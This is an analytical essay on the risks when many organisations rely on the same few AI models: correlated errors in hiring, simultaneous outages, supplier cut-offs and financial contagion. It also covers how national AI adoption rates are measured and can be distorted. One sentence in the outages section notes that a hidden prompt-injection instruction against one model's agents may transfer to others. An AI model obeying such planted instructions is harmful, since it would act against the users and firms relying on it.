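Few companies can make a leading model. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the world's main financial regulators, describes the AI supply chain in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) as five layers: chips, cloud computing, training data, models and applications. Chips are the most concentrated layer, but a few companies also dominate cloud computing. Building a model costs so much that banks often have to choose between buying one and doing without generative AI. Some suppliers now sell several layers together, on terms that discourage customers from using a competitor for any of them.

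A deadline narrows the choice further. An office that must be using AI by the end of the year has no time to commission its own system or run a long comparison, so it takes a ready-made product, such as ChatGPT, which American agencies could get for a dollar. Officials also copy early adopters, as Chinese cities did when they installed DeepSeek within weeks of one another.

Slower adoption would probably lead to concentration too, since large suppliers can spread their costs over more customers. Rapid adoption makes concentration worse because alternatives have less time to develop and dependence can grow before regulators have measured it.

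Britain has some of the best figures, though only for finance. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) survey firms every two years. These results come from Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) and from two accounts of the October 2026 survey, DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) and Declan Wraight's, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026):

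| | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems from outside suppliers | 17% | 33% | 39% |
| Share from outside suppliers among the systems that matter most to firms | – | 35% | 53% |
| Three largest suppliers' share of cloud computing | – | 73% | 79% |

The regulators warn against close comparison between years, because different firms responded. In 2026, 196 firms responded. Of respondents, 24 per cent reported deep knowledge of the AI they bought, compared with 77 per cent for systems they had built, and 81 per cent relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts.

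The three largest suppliers of AI models had 44 per cent of the supplier relationships that British firms reported in 2024. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 76 per cent of the financial companies it surveyed used OpenAI's models, 57 per cent Google's, 35 per cent Anthropic's and 15 per cent DeepSeek's. These shares add up to 183 per cent, so many companies use more than one supplier, though perhaps for different jobs. OpenAI was also the most common supplier among financial regulators, at 48 per cent.

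Comparable market shares for whole countries are hard to find. In a Financial Stability Board survey of its members in early 2025, just over half of the supervisors that collected data on AI published any of it.

### One error, three employers

Suppose three employers each wrongly reject 5 per cent of qualified applicants. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three reject the same person is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 8,000. If they use the same model and it judges each person the same way every time, the chance is 1 in 20. For 8,000 qualified people who apply to all three:

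| | Independent errors | Same model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections in total | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| People rejected by at least one employer | 1,141 | 400 |
| People rejected by all three | 1 | 400 |

Each employer makes 400 mistakes either way, so an audit of any one of them would give the same result in both cases. Sharing a model reduces the number of people who are wrongly rejected, but those people get no offer at all, which is usually much worse than missing one job out of three.

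Real cases lie between the two columns. Human recruiters share prejudices, so their errors are not independent, and employers who buy the same model may give it different instructions.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, simulated hiring with real CVs and job descriptions. They assumed that each firm interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked people at random, only about 1 applicant in 300 would get no interview. If all 20 used the same model for the same job, they would pick the same quarter, and 75 per cent of applicants would get none. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none. Some of that 20 per cent were weak candidates whom any sensible firm would reject, so not all of them were treated unfairly. But even when firms buy from different suppliers, applicants get far fewer than 20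 independent chances.

### A better algorithm that leaves both firms worse off

The three employers' shared model was no more accurate than separate judgements. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that sharing a more accurate model can also leave every firm worse off, even without an outage or other shock.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates using its own recruiters or an algorithm available to both. The two firms' recruiters are equally accurate and err independently. The algorithm is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, each hiring the highest-ranked candidate still available, and candidates accept any offer.

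A simpler version with invented numbers shows the effect. One candidate is outstanding and the rest are worth nothing to the firms. Each firm's recruiters rank her first 60 per cent of the time, and the algorithm ranks her first 80 per cent of the time. Any ranking that doesn't put her first puts her so low that no firm using it will reach her.

| | First firm's chance of hiring her | Second firm's chance |
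|---|---|---|
| Both use recruiters | 42% | 42% |
| Only the first uses the algorithm | 56% | 36% |
| Both use the algorithm | 40% | 40% |

(Here "first" and "second" only label the firms. Either may get to choose before the other.)

If both firms use recruiters, the firm that chooses first hires the candidate 60 per cent of the time. The other firm hires her in 60 per cent of the remaining cases, or 24 per cent of the time overall, so the average for the two firms is 42 per cent. If both use the algorithm, the first firm hires her 80 per cent of the time, but the second never does, because it uses the same list that missed her the first time. The average falls to 40 per cent. Yet each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does. Against a rival with recruiters, it hires her 56 per cent of the time with the algorithm and 42 per cent with recruiters. Against a rival with the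 algorithm, the figures are 40 and 36 per cent. Both firms therefore have reason to adopt the algorithm even though they would do better if both kept their recruiters, as with the two states that both shipped untested systems.

The general theorem requires two conditions. First, when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top person on either list must be better on average than the second person on that list. This makes an independent ranking valuable to the firm that chooses later. Second, that firm must do better on average when the earlier firm used a less accurate ranking, because good candidates are then more likely to still be available.

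Write U<sub>A</sub> or U<sub>H</sub> for the expected value of the earlier firm's hire when it uses the algorithm or human recruiters. Write U<sub>AH</sub> for the later firm's hire when the earlier one used the algorithm and the later one used humans, and so on. The proof then runs as follows:

1. Suppose the rival uses the algorithm. If the algorithm is only as accurate as the recruiters, a firm prefers its recruiters, because of the value of a fresh opinion. If the algorithm is nearly perfect, the firm prefers the algorithm.
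2. Accuracy can vary smoothly, so somewhere in between the firm is indifferent. At that point U<sub>A</sub> + U<sub>AA</sub> = U<sub>H</sub> + U<sub>AH</sub>.
3. The left side is also the total value of the two hires when both firms use the algorithm. If both used recruiters, the total would be U<sub>H</sub> + U<sub>HH</sub>.
4. U<sub>HH</sub> is larger than U<sub>AH</sub>, by the second condition, so the firms would get better people between them with recruiters.
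5. A slightly more accurate algorithm makes both firms strictly prefer it, while the total is still lower than with recruiters.

In the example, the point of indifference is an accuracy of 75 per cent. The paradox disappears above 84 per cent, where the shared algorithm beats two sets of recruiters. The theorem guarantees that a range like this one, from 75 to 84 per cent, exists, but not that a real product falls within it. As models improve, more of them may exceed it.

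Other evidence suggests that the loss is limited. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the most that firms could lose in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does "not pose a grave risk to the overall welfare". Among the simulated markets in which Kim and colleagues had firms use language models, firms hired worst when they all used one randomly chosen model, as Kleinberg and Raghavan would predict. They hired best when each used a recent model from a different company. Those models made more similar mistakes than a random selection did, but their higher accuracy outweighed the loss of variety.

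### How alike are the models' mistakes?

Kim and colleagues also measured how often different models make the same mistakes. They used two public sets of answers to multiple-choice questions, one covering 349 models and the other 71. When two models both answered a question wrongly, the researchers checked whether they chose the same wrong answer. This avoids counting two good models as alike just because both are often right. For CVs, the researchers subtracted a human rating from each of 20 models' ratings and correlated the differences across models.

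| | 349 models, 12,032 questions | 71 models, 14,042 questions | 20 models, 1,800 pairs of CV and job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected from random guessing | 13% | 33% | – |
| Two models of average accuracy from different companies | 40% | 60% | 0.65 |
| Added if the same company made both | 6.6 points | 2.2 points | 0.02, not significant |
| Added if both are one standard deviation more accurate | 5 points | 13.5 points | 0.09 |

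A shared developer was a weaker predictor of shared errors than one might expect, and in two of the three datasets higher accuracy was a much stronger one. A government that buys the best model from each of three companies may therefore get models that make many of the same errors. Company names can also be a poor guide to whether models are independent. A model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them.

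These comparisons have a weakness, which Kim and colleagues partly acknowledge. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so two good models developed independently might still choose the same wrong answer more often than random guessing would predict. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) develops this objection, showing that the amount of monoculture a researcher finds depends on how they define independence and which models and questions they sample.

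*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even higher figures, which need similar caution. On 568 forecasting questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and subtracting the same outcome from two forecasts creates some correlation by itself. Two forecasters who always answered "50 per cent" would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any insight or bias. Some of the answers may also have been in the models' training data.

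*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment closer to real use, in which Ron, Baudry and Monperrus had five coding agents, running 23 models between them, write 48 versions of the same program. Many versions failed in the same circumstances. This problem is not unique to AI, since Knight and Leveson found in the 1980s that programs written separately by people also fail together more often than chance predicts. But a company that uses one model to write code, defend it and look for flaws is likely to miss whatever that model tends to miss.

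Greater similarity does not always make results worse, however. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) finds that AI makes the wording of people's code more similar, but not necessarily their methods. Scores fell further on hidden test data in competitions where entries used more similar methods, but this link was no longer statistically significant once the analysis also accounted for similar wording.

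Overall, the studies support the claim that leading models' mistakes overlap a good deal. They provide much weaker evidence on how often this overlap harms anyone, because hardly any of them follow real decisions about real people. Most of the models studied are also old by the standards of late 2026. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) concludes that counting suppliers can overstate variety, and that auditors need to compare how the models behave.

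### Outages and security flaws

The best-known failure of a widely shared product involved security software, not a language model. On 19 July 2024 the American company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to customers' Windows computers, and by Microsoft's estimate 8.5 million of them crashed. That was less than 1 per cent of all Windows computers, but it included machines at airlines, banks and hospitals around the world, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many customers took days to recover because staff had to repair computers by hand.

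A hosted AI service usually comes back for everyone once the supplier fixes it. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed on the morning of 3 September 2026, which Walker's *Widespread AI outage underway* (2026) called unusual. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) gives the companies' explanations. OpenAI blamed a routing error that lasted about 34 minutes, and later recorded a second period of errors. Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, had an outage at its Memphis computing centre, and some of its services were disrupted for about three and a half hours. Users filed more than 35,000 reports about ChatGPT in the United States and 2,800 in India, according to Tiwari's *Global AI Blackout* (2026), but these counts don't show how many people were affected or how much work they lost.

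The companies have not identified a common cause. If each service were down 0.5 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all three would be down together for about one hour in 900 years. That makes a hidden shared dependency worth investigating, and SpaceXAI did apologise to "impacted compute partners". But outages may also overlap without a shared dependency, because they cluster at busy hours or because users who leave one failed service overload another. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* leaves the question open. Whatever the cause, a company that kept Claude as its backup for ChatGPT could have lost both that morning.

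A shared security flaw can last longer than an outage because the service still seems to work normally. A hidden instruction of the kind that could trick OpenClaw may work against every company whose agents use the same model, and may also work against similar models, since attacks designed for one model often transfer to others. In the 2026 British survey, 57 per cent of respondents rated the current risk of large-scale AI-related cyberattacks as high or severe.

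### When someone cuts off access

Access to an AI model can end without any technical fault. After the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, for example, staff had to replace Claude in national security systems whether or not it worked well. A supplier can also retire a model, raise its price or leave a country.

The supplier's nationality also matters for this danger. An Australian agency that buys from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could turn to the other two if one went bankrupt, but it could lose all three if the US government restricted exports, because all are American. An agency that runs its own copy of an open-weight model is safer, and the Financial Stability Board also thinks such models can reduce dependence on particular suppliers.

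Wraight reports that the British trade body techUK, whose members include technology suppliers, argues that finance does not need to "own the tech stack to be sovereign" and that control and choice matter more. This is reasonable if customers can switch suppliers in practice, but a bank that would need a year to move its work to a second supplier gains little control from having a contract with one.

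### What financial authorities fear

Financial authorities closely watch shared suppliers because problems can spread through them from one firm to another. In August 2026 Andrew Bailey, who heads both the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, asked firms to make sure that they and their common suppliers could recover from disruption, according to the Financial Stability Board (2026). In November the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warned that AI was deepening connections across the financial system "through common technologies and providers".

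They also fear that similar models could make traders behave alike. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank has examined how AI agents responding to similar information could amplify market swings. Suppose twenty funds use agents built on one model, and it misreads a company's statement as a sign of bankruptcy. Even if no trader is reckless, all twenty could sell within a minute. The price would then fall, and other funds that have borrowed to invest might have to sell too.

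This is mostly a worry about the future. In the 2026 British survey, 80 per cent of the firms that answered the detailed questions used AI agents, but only 2 per cent had agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9 per cent expected to use agents within a year for sensitive work such as executing trades or starting payments. Regulators may be slow to notice if that changes, because few of those the Financial Stability Board surveyed collected any data on whether AI was making markets move together.

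### Why a shared model may be safer

A country that relies on one model can concentrate its testing. Suppose a model gets one file in 200 wrong, as in the earlier example, and a government can check 300 files. If it spends all 300 checks on one shared model, it has about a 78 per cent chance of seeing at least one error. If it has three models with separate faults and checks 100 files for each, the chance of seeing an error in any particular model is 39 per cent, and the chance of seeing one in all three is 6 per cent. A repair to the shared model also reaches everyone who uses it. The Chinese guidelines that steer counties towards their province's model are based on much the same reasoning.

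Using a wider variety of models can also mean using weaker ones. A hospital that picks the fourth-best diagnostic model to avoid using the same one as its neighbours gives its patients worse advice. The Financial Stability Board says that a firm with too many suppliers may struggle to manage its systems.

Applicants also gain something. In the simulated labour markets of Kim and colleagues, each firm had one vacancy, so an applicant with several offers filled only one job and left the others open. When all the firms used one model, the people who found jobs got employers they liked better. People with little time to apply were also at less of a disadvantage. Someone who sent 30 applications was about twice as likely to find a job as someone who sent one, compared with seven times as likely when firms chose at random.

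These arguments are good when testers can find and repair a fault before it does much harm. They are weaker for faults that testers would probably miss, such as a slight bias against people with unusual careers. In the example, 22 per cent of tests on the shared model would miss the fault, and every user would then have it. The case for sharing also assumes that somebody pays for the better test. When agencies adopt a popular model in a hurry, each may think the others have checked it.

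### Fallbacks, second suppliers and reporting

Fallback procedures are the most dependable remedy for an outage or a cut-off. A benefits office might keep enough trained staff to handle emergency payments by hand, and switch the AI off for a day each year to test whether they can. This costs money and conflicts with the staff cuts that often justify the AI. Fallback procedures don't help with a shared error, because nobody starts using them while the system seems to work.

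A second supplier helps with outages only if it does not depend on the same cloud company or data centre as the first. The customer must also have tested the second model on its own work and practised switching. A second model can also help check accuracy, but only to a limited extent. An office could compare two models' answers and send every disagreement to a person, which would catch the cases where only one model is wrong. But on the 71-model dataset, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer about 60 per cent of the time, and the office would miss those cases. The cross-checking that China's guidelines for public bodies accept has this weakness.

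A cheaper precaution would be to release new AI models in stages. CrowdStrike sent its faulty update to all its customers at once, and afterwards promised to stage such releases. An AI supplier could likewise start with 1 per cent of users and low-risk tasks. This would limit the damage from sudden faults, but a small error in judging CVs might not show up for months.

Regulators have started with the companies that host the models. Britain's Treasury designated Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle as "critical third parties" to finance, and oversight began on 13 July 2026. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* explains that a failure at one of them could affect many firms or markets at once. The Next Web's *The UK just declared Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle ‘critical’* reports a Treasury finding that two-thirds of British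 firms rely on those four clouds. The EU has designated 19 technology suppliers under a similar law, according to National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector*. The British list does not include OpenAI or Anthropic, although a failure at either could now interrupt a lot of financial work. Both regimes cover only finance, so nobody has the same duty to watch for many hospitals or employers depending on the same model.

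Reporting on concentration would at least show where an economy depends on a few AI models. The Financial Stability Board suggests that authorities track how critical each AI service is, how many suppliers provide it and how easily customers could replace them. For each important use, an organisation could report the model and version, the cloud it runs on, and how long the work could continue without it. These reports still wouldn't show whether models with different names make similar errors. A regulator could check for this in hiring by giving the most widely used tools the same few thousand CVs and counting how many qualified people all of them reject. New York City already requires employers to have hiring algorithms audited, but Kim and colleagues point out that hardly anyone has studied what happens across several firms.

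## How national AI adoption is measured

Most governments have plenty of figures on how many people and firms use AI, but few know which AI models their economies depend on. Ministers quote the usage figures as if they were scores in a race, even though two figures for the same country at about the same time can differ more than fourfold because "using AI" can mean many things.

Suppose a country has 1,000 firms. In 600 of them, at least one employee has used a chatbot in the past two weeks. Only 100 use AI to produce the goods or services they sell, and 20 let it act without anyone reviewing what it does. The country's adoption rate is 60, 10 or 2 per cent, depending on which of these uses counts as adoption. If the 100 firms that use AI in production employ 40 per cent of all workers, a minister can also truthfully report a rate of 40 per cent by weighting firms by employment. The share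 of firms that let AI act without review matters most for safety, but statisticians are least likely to have that figure.

### The American survey and its changing question

The main official source in the United States is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. Every two weeks the Bureau asks 200,000 businesses of all sizes whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. In late 2025 only about 20,000 replied each time, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note. About one respondent in ten did not know, and the headline rate in effect counts them as non-users.

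Until November 2025, the Bureau asked about AI used "in producing goods or services". A firm that used AI only to write advertisements or do its accounts could correctly answer no. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) describes how the measured rate rose from about 10 to 17 per cent when the Bureau changed the phrase to "in any of its business functions". The new wording, rather than a sudden rise in AI use, caused the increase. It also changed how industries compared. By Allen's figures, the rate in professional services was almost five times the rate in manufacturing before the change and less than three times after it.

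The Bureau changed the wording again in October 2026, after an executive order on what federal agencies should call AI. Its questionnaire now asks whether a business used "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)" (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). The last survey with the old name put AI use at 24.6 per cent. The next two put it at 24.2 and 25.0 per cent, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a running record of the data kept by the consultancy Kent Applied. If the trend of the previous few months had continued, the second figure would have been nearly 26 per cent. The new name may have put off a few respondents, but two surveys are too few to tell.

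The Bureau doesn't sell AI and has no adoption target to meet, so its errors probably come from who replies and how they understand the question. Other American figures for late 2025, which Allen compares, are much higher:

| What the figure counts | Late 2025 |
|---|---|
| Firms that used AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 18% |
| Workers who use generative AI in their jobs | 41% |
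| Workers who used it every day in the past week | 12% |
| Workers whose employer uses large language models | 54% |
| Workers whose employer uses any kind of AI | 78% |

Firm size explains part of the gap between 18 and 78 per cent. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9 per cent of American firms but have 56 per cent of the jobs, and they use AI more. Weighting the Bureau's autumn 2026 rates for each firm size by employment raises the overall rate from about 23 to about 34 per cent, which is far too little to close the 60-point gap. The 78 per cent comes from a survey of senior executives, who may know more about their firm than whoever fills in the Bureau's form. But Allen suggests they may also feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency.

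Another method is to count the businesses that pay for AI. Ramp, whose platform businesses use to manage spending, found that 55.9 per cent of the American businesses in its data paid for an AI product in September 2026. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) points out that this method misses free tools and counts subscriptions that nobody uses. Ramp's customers are also not typical of American businesses. The summary of the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) nonetheless says that more than half of "all businesses" were paying for AI, although the Census Bureau found that under a quarter used it at the time.

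### Eurostat's list of eight technologies

Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, coordinates a survey in 32 countries of firms with at least 10 employees. Firms report whether they use any of eight kinds of AI, such as speech recognition and text generation, for any purpose. In 2025, 20 per cent of EU firms used at least one, up from 8.1 per cent in 2023, according to *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026), a summary by the Italian telecoms company Gruppo TIM.

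In Europe, the share of firms using AI for any purpose is on average five times the share using it in production. St. Louis Fed economists applied this pattern to the American production figure for early 2025, about 7 per cent, and predicted that 34 per cent of American firms used AI for some purpose. The Census Bureau's broader question found half that. The economists think the difference may arise partly because the European survey lists specific AI technologies. Somebody who would answer no to a general question about AI may see "speech recognition" on a list and remember that the office transcribes its meetings. If the list explains part of the gap, another change of wording could raise the American rate again without any firm changing what it does.

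### What suppliers can see

For each quarter, Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product. It starts from anonymous records of activity on over a billion Windows devices and then adjusts for people who use other devices, according to Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026). The estimate for the second quarter of 2026 was 18.8 per cent of the world's working-age population. The United Arab Emirates led with 73.3 per cent, according to the Thai news agency InfoQuest (2026).

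This method doesn't rely on people to remember or admit that they use AI. But Microsoft sells AI, and a government whose country ranks low is a likely customer. In places where most people go online by phone, the estimate also depends heavily on the adjustments. According to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026), coverage is limited in Russia, Iran and parts of China.

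Anthropic publishes an Economic Index based on conversations with its model, Claude. One of its measures divides a country's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population, so a country where the two shares are equal scores 1. In September 2025, Singapore scored 4.6 and India 0.27. A low score may only mean that people there prefer ChatGPT, so the index is a poor guide to a country's total use of AI.

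Anthropic's usage data are better for measuring the depth of adoption. Since January 2026, Anthropic (2026) has also published estimates of how complex people's tasks are, how much autonomy they give Claude and how often Claude succeeds. These estimates come closer to what a safety regulator would want than anything in the business surveys. However, Anthropic produces them by having Claude answer questions about the transcripts, so Anthropic's own model judges whether its product succeeded. A transcript also can't show whether the user later found a mistake.

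### Chinese counts and the 70 per cent target

China's count of 602 million generative AI users at the end of 2025 included anyone who had used the technology in the previous six months. The length of that period strongly affects the count. Someone who asks a chatbot a question once every two months will always be in a six-month count, but has only about a one in four chance of being in a two-week count.

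The Chinese count puts AI use at 42.8 per cent of the population. That would have placed China eighth in Microsoft's ranking for early 2026, but China was not in the top 25, where the lowest rate was 30.2 per cent. An earlier Microsoft estimate for China was only 15.4 per cent. Microsoft probably misses a lot of Chinese use, and the Chinese count includes many people who barely use AI. The claim that AI has passed 80 per cent penetration in key industries has an additional problem. The NDRC, the agency that announced it, also coordinates the AI+ campaign and has an interest in its success.

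The State Council's undefined target of over 70 per cent for smart devices and AI agents is harder still to check. It could mean:

- the share of people who have used an agent, perhaps only once;
- the share of people who own a smart device, such as an AI phone or a connected car;
- the share of new phones, computers and cars sold with AI built in;
- the share of firms in which somebody uses an agent;
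- the share of workers whose employer uses one;
- the share of industries, or of the six fields in the plan, with at least one agent in use;
- the share of tasks that agents carry out.

China could come close to having AI in 70 per cent of new devices just because manufacturers add it to every model and people replace their old phones. But having agents carry out 70 per cent of all tasks by 2027 would transform the economy.

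If officials in the imaginary country count any use of a chatbot, adoption is 60 per cent, and it would reach 70 per cent if one employee in each of 100 more firms asked a chatbot one question. If they count only AI that acts without review, they need 680 more firms to reach 70 per cent. The quickest way to gain some is to remove the reviewers from firms that already use AI, so a target based on this definition would reward removing oversight.

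### Who leads depends on the measure

European countries change places dramatically between Microsoft's estimate for individuals and Eurostat's survey of firms:

| Country | People who used generative AI, early 2026 | Firms that used any AI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 31.2%, 22nd in the world | 42%, first in the EU |
| Finland | Outside the top 25 | 37.8%, second |
| Sweden | 36.1%, 17th | 35%, third |
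| Italy | 30.2%, 25th | 16.4%, below average |
| Poland | 31.0%, 24th | 8.4%, second from bottom |

Danes and Poles are almost equally likely to use generative AI, but Danish firms are five times as likely as Polish ones to report using some form of AI. Many Poles could be using chatbots at home, or at work without telling their employers, which would explain the difference. (The Polish figure for firms comes from The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*.)

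The United States' position also depends on the measure. The St. Louis Fed economists found that American workers are more likely than European workers to use AI in their jobs, but Europe is ahead in the firm surveys. Microsoft ranked the United States 21st in both of the first two quarters of 2026, with 33.0 per cent of its working-age population using AI in the second, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). Anthropic reports that the United States has by far the highest total use of Claude, followed by India. India's score per head is low, so its high total is a poor guide to how common Claude use is in such a populous country.

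Small differences in rank mean very little. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) ranks the United States, Denmark, Germany and Poland 21st to 24th, with adoption rates between 31.3 and 31.0 per cent. A slightly different adjustment for mobile phones could reverse their order.

A high rank isn't good evidence that a government's campaign worked. South Korea's adoption rate rose by more percentage points than any other country's in the second quarter of 2026, lifting it to 12th, about a year after its parliament ended the AI textbook programme. Microsoft links an earlier Korean surge to the release of GPT-5, which was much better at Korean than previous models. People seem to have adopted AI without needing a deadline, because it became more useful to them.

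### Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart, a British economist, observed in the 1970s that statistical patterns tend to break down when governments use them to control the economy. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops measuring well once it becomes a target. If a hospital's doctors are free to ignore an AI assistant and most of them use it every day, it probably helps them. If the director then makes daily use a condition of promotion, doctors will open the assistant every morning whether or not it helps, and the number of users will no longer be a good measure of its value.

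Some employers force staff to use AI. Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said in a 2025 interview that he had given his engineers a week to sign up for AI coding tools and had fired some who didn't and had no good reason. He required only that they sign up, so the number of users at Coinbase that week partly reflected engineers' desire to keep their jobs. China's warning to government departments against forcing staff to use AI suggests that it happens there too.

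Some companies have also exaggerated their use of AI. In 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for making false claims about it. They were trying to impress clients, not to meet a national target, but a firm that misleads its clients about AI may well make the same claims in a survey.

These examples don't show that national figures are badly inflated. Coinbase has only a few thousand employees, and nobody seems to have measured how much of any country's reported use is forced or invented. The risk of inflation is greatest where the people who report a number are also judged by it, as with Chinese districts that compete over how many agents they run, or Pentagon offices whose funding depends on usage. The risk is smaller for the Census Bureau's survey, because an American shop owner gains nothing by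 claiming to use AI. Microsoft's ranking falls in between, because governments can't edit it but may still want to influence it. *UAE pulls ahead in global ranking on AI adoption* (Jassem, 2026) shows that the Emirati press already treats it as a league table, and a government could raise its rate by telling every civil servant to open a chatbot once a quarter.

### Adoption and productivity

Governments want AI adoption mainly because they expect it to make their economies more productive, but so far the link between adoption and productivity is weak. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69 per cent of the firms used AI, nine in ten executives said it had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected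 it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three.

One reason may be that the executives themselves used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. If that work would otherwise have taken two hours, AI saves half an hour in a 40-hour week, or a little over 1 per cent. A whole firm would save that much only if everybody used AI as its executives do. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) found similarly shallow use among American workers. In more than 80 per cent of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but fewer than 3 per cent of job tasks are done with AI by at least half of the people who perform them.

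Yotzov and colleagues report that more productive firms use AI more, but this doesn't show that AI made them productive, since well-run firms tend to adopt most new technology early. Benaich reports that 37 per cent of respondents to a mid-2026 survey by the consultancy McKinsey credited AI with some improvement in their organisation's earnings, though this was their own estimate and over a third of them worked for companies with revenue above $1 billion.

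A delay would not be surprising. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) describes the usual sequence for a general-purpose technology: it gets better and cheaper, firms adopt it widely, and then gains appear in national statistics. Alternatively, the executives may have missed gains already under way when they looked back over three years. Either way, a government that wants growth would do better to measure it directly. For China, Arcesati suggests tracking output per worker in each industry instead of the number of robots installed.

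### What a safety-aware measure would record

These adoption rates don't show whether anyone tested the AI before relying on it, how often it is wrong, or who it has harmed. A benefits office adds one to the total whether its system is excellent or dreadful. If the office withdraws a faulty system, the total drops, so a sensible decision looks like the country falling behind.

Benaich recommends that organisations compare each use of AI with how they did the work before, on error rate, amount of human review, quality, speed and full cost. A national measure of safety would also include whether the organisation tested the system in its intended use, what incidents followed, and whether it has withdrawn the system and why. Several bodies already collect some of this information.

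Incidents have the most public records. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, and a monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, gather reports of harm from AI around the world. Both rely largely on news reports, so they are much more likely to include a chatbot insulting a celebrity than a pension system slightly underpaying a thousand people. The EU's AI Act will require makers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to regulators.

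| What to record | Who already collects some of it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| How much AI does without review | Anthropic, for Claude; British regulators, for financial firms | Other suppliers and most industries |
| Testing before launch | US federal inventories, for high-impact uses | Test results, and nearly all private firms |
| Errors in use | Some organisations, for themselves | Public figures that outsiders can compare |
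| Incidents | The AI Incident Database and the OECD | Harm that nobody notices or reports |
| Withdrawn systems | US federal inventories, which list retired uses | Reliable reasons for the withdrawal |

The Census Bureau surveys the same firm four or five times a year, so it could already count the firms that reported using AI in spring but not in autumn. Adding a question about why they stopped would distinguish firms that found a cheaper tool from those that found too many mistakes. The Bureau also runs an occasional supplement to its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* on how businesses use AI, and this would be a natural place to ask whether they tested it on their own work first.

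A government could then publish the adoption rate alongside a tested adoption rate, which would count only firms that had tested AI on their own work. If 30 of the 100 firms that use AI in production in the imaginary country had tested it this way, the adoption rate would be 10 per cent and the tested adoption rate 3 per cent. Incident counts would also become more useful, because the government could check whether incidents had risen faster than use.

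Goodhart's law applies to safety figures too. If ministers set a target for how many organisations adopt AI and test it, firms will call a ten-minute trial a test, and if officials lose promotions over incidents, they will report fewer of them. The best protection is probably to have outsiders inspect a small random sample. An auditor would learn more by visiting 200 of the organisations that claimed to have tested their AI, asking to see the test cases and rerunning some of them, than by sending a form to 200,000.
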